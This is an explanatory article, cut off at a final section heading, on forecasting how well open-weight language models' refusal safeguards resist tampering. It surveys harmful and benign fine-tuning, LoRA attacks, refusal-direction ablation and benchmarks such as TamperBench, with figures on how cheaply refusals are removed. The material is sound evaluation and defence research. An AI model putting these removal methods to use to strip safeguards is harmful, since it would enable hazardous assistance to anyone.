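# Predicting from a model's internal geometry how well its safeguards resist tampering

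## What tampering does to an open-weight model's safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and change. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen language models are well-known examples. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. These protections, which are built into the weights, are the model's safeguards. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activity while it runs, in a way that weakens the safeguards, on purpose or by accident. Tamper resistance is how much effort this takes and how much of its ordinary usefulness the model loses. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model. Newer research examines whether measurements of the model's internals, made before release and without any attack,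 could forecast the result.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. These protections don't carry over to published weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially switch off any external filter and that nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make tampering onerous, so tamper resistance is a matter of degree.

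### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers that determine the prediction. The model has billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The matrices are grouped into layers, which are computing steps that each token passes through in order. Between layers, the model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes something from the activations it receives and adds the result to them. A forward pass is one run of a prompt through all the layers, and recording the activations along the way takes almost no extra computation.

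Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ the standing instructions that come before it, and $a_i$ the answer the trainer wants. The search makes the wanted answers more probable. The formula has no term for safety, and a hospital adapting a model to its records uses the same procedure as someone trying to remove a model's refusals.

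Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which uses less memory. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they have 65,536 entries in total, 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the file of changes from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA made it affordable for small teams to customise large models, and also to tamper with them.

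### Refusal and missing knowledge

Safeguards in the weights come in two kinds. One is refusal, where the model could produce the harmful answer but has learned to decline. The other is missing knowledge, where the model never learned the hazardous material or its developer removed it.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the capabilities needed to fulfill them. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used artificial tasks to track what happened to each capability during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changed the capabilities themselves and mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A few steps of further training on a relevant task were enough to bring back a capability the wrapper had hidden.

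*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from real chat models. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until they answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The rate of unsafe answers rose to as much as 85.7%. They argue that safety training teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that the fine-tuning disturbs this route but leaves the recognition of harm intact. When they decoded the damaged model's activations layer by layer, the signal for refusal still grew towards the output, but the signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the intact model's final-layer activation into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance. This is limited evidence for their account, because the next word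 follows almost directly from the final-layer activation, so copying the activation also copies the answer. The ease of repair is better evidence, because two simple remedies worked and neither could have taught the model from scratch what counts as harmful. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, and forcing the reply to begin with an apology, without changing the weights, cut them from 85.7% to about 35%.

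An attacker who removes refusal therefore doesn't need to teach the model anything new, and the danger depends on what the model could already do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by comparing models' dangerous capabilities with safeguards intact and with them removed. The gap between the two grew with model size across Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

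A safeguard that relies on missing knowledge is much harder to undo, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material they had missed, over ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not revive the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations harmful text produces. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. Casper and colleagues read the evidence on filtering as favourable for whole scientific domains and unfavourable for propensities such as toxicity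 or the refusal of harmful requests. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, aims at the same protection, but a short bout of fine-tuning, called a relearning attack, often brings the knowledge back.

### Three routes by which safeguards are lost

In harmful fine-tuning, the most direct attack, the attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The small number of examples needed came as a surprise in 2023. Qi and colleagues used ten to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and measured the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest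 Llama 2 chat model on one graphics processor for under $200. The model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the attack and five afterward. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the attack caused no loss of knowledge that the test could detect.

The second route is fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards even when no one intends it. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers, and the safeguards weakened again, though less. Guo and colleagues took their 100 harmless examples from the same collection.

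| Experiment | Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 0% | 85.7% |
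| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 0% | 24.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, extra safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 0% | 72.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, extra safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 0% | 0.1% |

The two teams used different test requests and different judges, so the rows are comparable only within a team. Still, the last four rows are a reason not to call a model fragile or robust without naming the attack. Training on the same 100 examples destroyed the Qwen model's refusals when every weight could change but left them intact under LoRA. The loss of general ability also varied. Guo and colleagues describe it as mild, which fits Qwen, whose MMLU score fell by three points, but the Llama model's fell by fourteen. The content of the examples doesn't explain much either. When the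 team picked the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, unsafe answers still reached 54%, compared with 83% for a random pick.

Direct editing, the third route, involves no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in each of 13 open chat models, erasing one direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing. An attacker can erase the direction while the model runs, or edit the weights once for the same effect.

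Resistance to one kind of tampering does not carry over to another. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes safety training guided by probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations. Some of the resulting models resisted direct editing, but fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed their safety, even when every conversation was harmless. One explanation, which the paper offers but does not test, is that the safety depended on a small LoRA update that further training overrode. The 2023 findings have also held up at larger scale. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found at least one effective attack for each of 21 open-weight models.

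### Directions, subspaces and projection

Most of the proposed forecasts use simple geometry that can be shown in two dimensions. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, a model's average activation might be (2, 1) on harmful requests and (1.4, 0.2) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the vector $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. In this toy model, $r$ is the refusal direction, the direction along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers.

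To find how far an activation $x$ reaches along $r$, multiply the matching entries and add. The harmful average gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the harmless one gives 1. The projection of $x$ onto $r$ is $r$ scaled by that number: (1.2, 1.6) for the harmful average, (0.6, 0.8) for the harmless. Directional ablation subtracts it:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

Both averages land on (0.8, −0.6). They are now the same point, and no later layer can tell them apart.

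A second type of harmful request might have an average activation of (2.2, −0.4). Its component along $r$ is the same as the harmless average's, and subtracting that component moves it to (1.6, −1.2), still one unit away from the others. To erase this difference too, an attacker would have to remove the direction (0.8, −0.6). The set of all combinations of the two directions is the subspace they span, which here is the whole plane. Removing it would send every activation to (0, 0) and destroy the model. Removing a safeguard therefore does more damage when it is spread over several directions. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so an attacker can usually remove a few directions without destroying the model. The damage depends on how many are removed and what else relies on them.

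A defender can apply the same arithmetic to weights. Suppose a proposed change to two weights is (2, 1), and safety is most sensitive in the direction $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the projection onto $r$ leaves a change of (0.8, −0.6), which should not disturb safety. Defences that project updates into a "null space" use this method. Safeguards erode during training even though a random update would barely touch the sensitive directions. On average, a random update puts a share $d/n$ of its squared length into any given subspace, where $d$ is the dimension of the subspace and $n$ that of the whole space. With 100 sensitive directions among seven billion weights, that is one part in 70 million. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update which starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend towards them as training continues,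 so a projection measured at the start gives false reassurance.

### The forecasting problem

An auditor has a model $M$ and a set of calibration prompts $C$, some harmful and some harmless. Before release, and without attacking $M$, the auditor computes a score $s(M, C)$ from its activations or weights. Later, testers or real attackers apply a set of attacks, each with a fixed budget of data and compute, and record how much harmful compliance (or hazardous knowledge) each attack elicits while the model remains useful. The worst result is $Y(M)$. The score is good to the extent that it ranks a collection of models in the same order as $Y$. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a score unrelated to $Y$ would order about half of them correctly by chance.

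The auditor may tune the formula for $s$ on other models that have already been attacked, but must finalize it before seeing any result for $M$, including whether a high score means strong or weak resistance.

Testing the model's behaviour before release cannot replace such a score. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two models built from the same starting point, one of which was exposed to harmful examples before its safety training. Both resist a standard set of attacks about equally well, so the test does not reveal this difference in training. A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their safety training. The version that initially refused the most harmful requests was one of those whose safeguards failed under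 direct editing.

Running attacks in advance would show how well a model's safeguards resist those particular attacks, but it is slow. O'Brien and colleagues report that their adversarial fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors for a model of modest size, and a serious audit would repeat such runs across many attacks and settings. Computing a score from activations takes minutes, since it requires forward passes on perhaps a few hundred prompts. Springer and colleagues hope for a move from "reactive red-teaming to predictive diagnostics for open-weight model deployment".

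Nobody can settle from first principles whether a higher score should predict more or less resistance to tampering. If harmful and harmless requests separate cleanly along one direction, the toy example suggests that the safeguards will resist tampering poorly, since one subtraction removes the difference. Agnihotri and colleagues draw that lesson from their experiment. The version that combined filtered data, rewritten texts, warning tags and explicit refusals lost the least under editing, which they attribute to a safeguard spread across many features. However, they inferred the spread from the training recipe without measuring it, and they tested only 50 harmful requests per model.

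Knowing exactly where a safeguard lies could equally help a defender shield it, as null-space methods try to do. *Safe LoRA* (2024) describes one such attempt to preserve safety during fine-tuning. In its experiments, training on harmful data raised a harmfulness score to 4.66, but with the defence in place the score ended slightly below the original model's. This helps people who fine-tune in good faith, but someone who downloads the weights to remove the safeguards can leave the defence out.

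It is also possible that clean separation does not predict resistance to tampering at all. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that brief fine-tuning on harmless data cut the refusal rate of models with one kind of safety training from 90% to 10% in one test. A probe could still detect a strong safety signal in the tuned models' hidden states, although the models no longer acted on it.

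## Measuring tamper resistance by attack, the outcome to be forecast

Checking a forecast of tamper resistance requires attacking the models and recording what happens. Researchers do this in different ways, and their choices affect which models are rated resistant. A score computed from a model's internals may therefore predict resistance as measured by one method but not by another.

### What counts as a successful attack

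A model that fails under one attack out of nine can have the same worst-case result as a model that fails under all nine. The worst case matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker can try every attack in private and keep whatever works. An average over attacks also gives a rough idea of how long it would take to find an attack that works.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TAMPERTEST* that most evaluations test a model only before and after the attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps of fine-tuning and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, but both fail a test given only at the end. Attackers can also save copies of the model during fine-tuning and keep the best one, which may not be the last.

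Attackers also want a model that still works. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the fine-tuning run that made Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible, regardless of lost utility, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The tampered model scored as harmful because it complied with requests, but it would have been little help with anything difficult. Evaluators therefore limit how much utility the model can lose, and the limit is partly arbitrary. Hossain and colleagues allow a drop of 10% in their main results. Raising the limit to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the resistance of those two models depends partly on how much lost utility the attacker will accept.

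The 10% is relative to the model's own score before the attack. A model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%, and one that starts at 18% may fall to about 16%. If a defence has already damaged the model, the permitted drop is measured from a much lower score, so readers need the starting score to interpret the result. Chance also affects whether a model stays within the limit. With the 560 questions used, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, almost half the permitted drop of 4.5 points.

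Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. Anyone calibrating a forecast has to rely mostly on academic attacks on smaller models.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, provides the most systematic results for refusal. It covers 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers hardened against attack.

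Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two do so directly, one changing all the weights and the other using LoRA. A third uses examples in a second language. The other three, known as jailbreak-tuning, combine the harmful examples with the kinds of prompt people use to keep a model from refusing. Two further attacks fine-tune on harmless text, to imitate cases where someone weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth manipulates the internal representation of the prompt while the model runs, without changing the weights.

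For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The team discarded those that broke the 10% limit and kept the most harmful of the rest. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a test in which a judge model checks whether an answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, then combines these into a score from 0 to 1.

Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82 when training all weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker loses little by choosing the simplest method. The attack on internal representations had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

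| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.82–0.85 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hardened with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

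Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, had opposite effects in two model families. Post-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful than their base versions under nearly all attacks. In Llama 3, the instruction-tuned model ended up more harmful than the base model at 1 billion parameters, but the difference was very modest at 3 and 8 billion.

The parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain this. After tampering, the two versions of Llama-3-8B refused equally often, about 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Its training had made it better at following instructions, and it kept that skill after the attack. Post-trained Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base version, 15% against 9%, and its harmful answers were also weaker. At 8 billion parameters, the two Qwen3 versions refused almost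 equally often, and the post-trained one differed mainly in giving weaker answers. Post-training therefore improved Qwen3's score, but only partly by strengthening the safeguard.

Hardening mostly failed. CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations on harmful prompts close together, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against malicious attacks. The model hardened with TAR, which simulates attacks during training, showed some resistance. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the original. A more lenient grader that accepted answers in the wrong format raised its score only to 24%, so most of the drop was a real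 loss of ability.

The team also built its own defended models by applying seven published methods to three starting models. Four of the methods left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the average malicious score still reached at least 0.70. These runs used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit the models tested here. Ordinary training on the same data did just as much damage as CTRL, one of the two damaging methods, so the data or the training settings may be the cause.

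### Too little left to predict

All 21 models broke, so someone could have predicted this without examining any of them. Predicting how harmful each model becomes is only a little more informative, because the worst-case scores among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters span 0.04.

Some of that small spread must be noise. A search can miss the best configuration, a judge can misread an answer, and another set of prompts would give a slightly different result. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the models' true values and $\sigma_N$ that of the noise. Even a perfect predictor of the true values can then be expected to correlate with the measured ones at no more than

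$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_N^2}}$$

If the true values differ by about 0.01 and the noise is about 0.02, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.45. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.4 might therefore dismiss a nearly perfect predictor. But with only a handful of models, a useless predictor could also easily reach 0.4 by chance.

The scores are crowded together partly because of the judge. Hossain and colleagues rescored the same answers with a smaller judge trained to imitate the first. The average malicious scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models then ranged from 0.69 to 0.76, a wider spread than the 0.82 to 0.85 of the undefended models under the original judge. The choice of safety test affects the measured outcome even more. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in StrongREJECT had rank correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71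 with changes in three other safety benchmarks, so a score that perfectly forecast changes in StrongREJECT would still be a mediocre forecast of changes in the others.

Adding small models to the sample makes the variation misleadingly large. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and that of Qwen3-8B 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer. A predictor that only detected a model's size would therefore appear to forecast tamper resistance in this sample. Researchers can guard against this by comparing models of similar ability, or by reporting refusals separately from the quality of the answers.

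The differences were larger when the team weakened the LoRA attack by using fewer steps and mostly harmless data. This weaker attack took undefended Qwen3-8B to a score of 0.56. After hardening with Booster, which the team had tuned against this attack, the same model reached only 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack still took all of these defended models to at least 0.82. Booster therefore made the attack harder but not impossible, and testing only at full strength would not have shown this.

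The effort an attack takes is therefore a more promising outcome to forecast than whether it succeeds, because effort can differ between models even when every model's safeguards eventually fail.

### Scoring the whole attack

One way to account for effort is to test a model repeatedly during the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed did this for 11 models in work presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps in four attacks, each with different training data, and tested it every 100 steps.

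They were interested in hazardous knowledge, so their measure of safety is the share of questions a model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Their tamper resistance integral multiplies the two at each moment and averages the product over the attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

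Here $S(t)$ is safety and $C(t)$ is capability after $t$ steps, and $T$ is the length of the attack. The paper's definition omits the division by $T$, but the published values, which are all below 1, only make sense with it.

Three hypothetical models show how the integral behaves. Each has constant capability, and its safety changes linearly between tests.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Product at step 0 | Product at step 500 | TRI |
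|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 0.7 until step 400, 0.3 at step 500 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.396 |
| Early collapse | 0.7 at step 0, 0.3 from step 100 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.204 |
| Safe but incapable | 0.92 throughout | 0.15 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

For the late collapse, the product stays at 0.42 over four of the five intervals and averages 0.30 over the last, so the integral is (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.396. For the early collapse, it is (0.30 + 4 × 0.18) / 5 = 0.204. The two models have the same scores at the start and end, but the integral for the late collapse is almost twice as large. The third model is the safest throughout but has the lowest integral, because its safety is multiplied by a capability of only 0.15.

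Averaging safety and capability separately, then multiplying the averages, would be less strict. A model that was perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half, would average 0.5 on each and score 0.25. The integral of the product is zero for this model because it was never safe and capable at the same time.

Llama 3 8B Instruct hardened with TAR is a real example of the safe but incapable model. It had the lowest integral of the 11, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. WMDP-bio questions have four options, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, for a safety of about 0.75. A safety of 0.917 means that the model was right only 8% of the time. It was probably failing to give usable answers, which fits the formatting failures that Hossain and colleagues found in a TAR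 model.

Dahlgren and Muhamed give two values for this model's integral, 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Safety can't exceed 1, so the average product of safety and capability can't exceed the average capability, which they report as 0.144. If that figure is right, 0.161 is impossible and 0.145 is barely possible, even with rounding. The model ranks lowest with either value, because the next-lowest model scores 0.194.

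The rest of the ranking is less certain. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358 and Qwen3 1.7B second with 0.334, ahead of both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 models. The next four models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored between 0.297 and 0.321. One of them was hardened with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations during training. It ranks above the undefended baseline by only 0.005, and the baseline is the later Llama 3.1. Changing one setting of the attack on that baseline moved its integral by 0.022, almost the full range of the four scores. The tests used 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

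The integral also depends on things other than resistance. If a model is useful as released but loses its capabilities whenever someone fine-tunes it on hazardous material, the attacker gains nothing, which is a good result for the defender. But the loss of capability lowers the integral just as if the developer had released a broken model. TamperBench handles this case better because it counts an attack that ruins the model as a failed attack. The integral also measures levels of safety and capability, whereas a defender cares about losses. A model that nobody had tried to make safe could score 0.32 with a steady safety of 0.4 and capability of 0.8. Forecasters can avoid both problems by keeping the safety and capability curves separate.

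### Counting the attacker's effort

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance directly as the number of training updates an attacker needs to reach a target, using the fastest attack in a stated family. They set the target as a level of training loss and note that a limit on lost utility can be added. With a harmfulness target instead, the effort needed to break a model $M$ is

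$$E(M) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \min\{\, t : H_a(t) \ge h \ \text{ and } \ U_a(t) \ge (1-\delta)\, U_0 \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the family of attacks, $H_a(t)$ and $U_a(t)$ are the model's harmfulness and utility after $t$ updates of attack $a$, $U_0$ is its utility before the attack, $h$ is the harmfulness that counts as success, and $\delta$ is the share of utility the attacker will give up. TamperBench's limit corresponds to $\delta$ = 0.1. If a model survives all the attacks an evaluator can afford, the evaluator knows only that $E(M)$ is larger than the budget.

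Measured tamper resistance depends heavily on who runs the attacks. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps. A forecast calibrated on the defenders' own figures would therefore overestimate resistance.

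A count of updates is also not a fully objective measure, because it depends on how the model's weights are written down. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the attacker wants it to be 1. The loss is ½(θ − 1)², and each update moves the weight by 0.1 times the slope, which closes 10% of the remaining gap. Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates. Now write the weight as $\theta = 2\varphi$ and train $\varphi$ instead, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The slope with respect to $\varphi$ is twice as large, and each change in $\varphi$ counts double in $\theta$, so each update closes 40% of the remaining gap and the attacker needs only five. Increasing the step size fourfold would have had the same effect, which is one reason careful evaluators search over attack settings.

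Large models can be rewritten in similar ways that speed up learning in some weights and slow it in others, which a change in the overall step size can't reproduce. Rosati and colleagues applied one such rewriting, which left the model's outputs unchanged, to the biology-filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 updates of an attack, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of the biology questions in the attack's training set correctly, the rewritten one 69.3%, and an unfiltered model 68.9%. Another rewriting slowed the unfiltered model, which then needed 225 updates to reach 60%, while the original filtered model needed 150.

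Their evidence is not strong enough to support their conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once evaluators account for this effect. They repeated each attack three times, with standard deviations of up to five points for these figures. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one, 54.0% to 60.0%. The 293 updates are also a small fraction of the 10,000 steps over which O'Brien and colleagues tested their models. The experiment does establish that evaluators shouldn't interpret a difference of a few dozen updates as a difference in what two models know.

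Casper and colleagues list tokens, compute and effort as alternatives to steps for measuring an attack, and evaluators have no agreed standard. Measuring compute lets evaluators include the failed trials of a search, which a count of steps in the successful run leaves out. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measures compute, but for attacks that use only prompts. It records the average compute an attacker has used by the time half of the attempts have succeeded. It also calculates the area under the curve of success against compute, so that a model scores worse if attacks succeed with less compute. Both measures would also work for fine-tuning attacks.

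Even a good forecast of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards may be of little practical use if that effort is always small. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone can yet build in enough resistance to matter. At that rate, breaking a model that takes ten times as many steps would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining hazardous training data would hinder an attacker.

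### Are newer models harder to edit?

Direct editing of the weights has no training steps to count. Evaluators can instead fix a limit on side effects and ask how much refusal is left after the best edit within it. In November 2026, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used this approach to test a claim by the developer of a newer editing method, who had reported that older methods increasingly fail on recent models. ("Abliteration" is the common name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing.)

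Young compared an older and a newer release from each of four model families, all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and two smaller Qwen models. The study used four methods on the larger models. Three estimate refusal directions and remove them, and the fourth optimises changes to the weight matrices without an explicit direction. Each method had 100 trials per model. A fixed rule picked the trial with the fewest refusals among those within the limit, and a judge model then counted how many of 972 new harmful prompts the edited model still refused.

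The limit applies to a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities $q$ for the first token of an answer have moved from the original probabilities $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence had to be at most 0.1. For example, it would be 0.087 if the original model was equally likely to begin with either of two words and the edited model began with one 70% of the time and the other 30%.

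The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused. The last column takes the most successful of the four edits.

| Model | Unedited | Direction-based edits, average | Optimisation-based edit | Most successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 61.4 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 66.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
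| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 21.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Only the OLMo results clearly support the claim. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but after direction-based edits the newer one's refusal rate was 37 points higher, with a 95% interval of 22 to 52 points. The difference appeared with all three direction-based methods and with prompts from different sources. The judge comes from the same developer as OLMo, which might have biased the count, but the difference was still 32 points with a second judge from elsewhere. The optimisation-based edit removed refusal from both models about equally well.

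Mistral's newer model was no harder to edit than the older one, even though it refused 18 points more before editing. Qwen's newer model kept 27 points more refusal than the older one after one direction-based edit, 5 points less after another, and 34 points more after the optimisation-based edit. Gemma's newer model kept slightly more refusal on average after direction-based edits, but almost none after the optimisation-based edit. The small increase came entirely from a set of 200 prompts about malicious code that Young compiled. On public prompt sets, the newer Gemma was easier to edit.

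Repeating a search can change the result considerably. On the two small Qwen models, a second run of each search changed the remaining refusal by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. With the optimisation-based edit, the newer small model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one in the first run and no more in the second. The larger models had one run each, so Young had to assume their results are similarly noisy. Under both of the study's noise models, OLMo's increase after direction-based edits was the only difference between an older and a newer release that clearly exceeded the noise.

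The limit on side effects was not very effective either. First-token divergence did not correlate with lost capability, and one edit within the limit lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on five benchmarks by an average of 21 points. An evaluator who wants to represent an attacker's interests would need to test capability directly, as TamperBench does.

Still, the outcome varies widely between models. For one of the direction-based methods, the remaining refusal ranged from 3.6% to 65.0% across the eight larger models, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 9 points, as on the small models, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.92. That is high enough to tell good predictors from bad ones, although eight models is a small sample.

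The variation shrinks when the attacker can choose the method. In the last column the standard deviation is under 9 points, no more than the assumed noise, though the noise is probably smaller when little refusal remains. A more determined attacker would shrink the variation further. For Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, Young found publicly available edited versions that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the prompts, with hardly any loss of capability. A predictor might therefore accurately forecast which models resist a particular edit at a particular budget without helping anyone decide which are safe to publish.

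Weight-editing attacks are also quick to run, which weakens the case for predicting their results to save time. On a single graphics processor, a search of 100 trials on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one.

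## Measuring how separable refusal is in a model's activations

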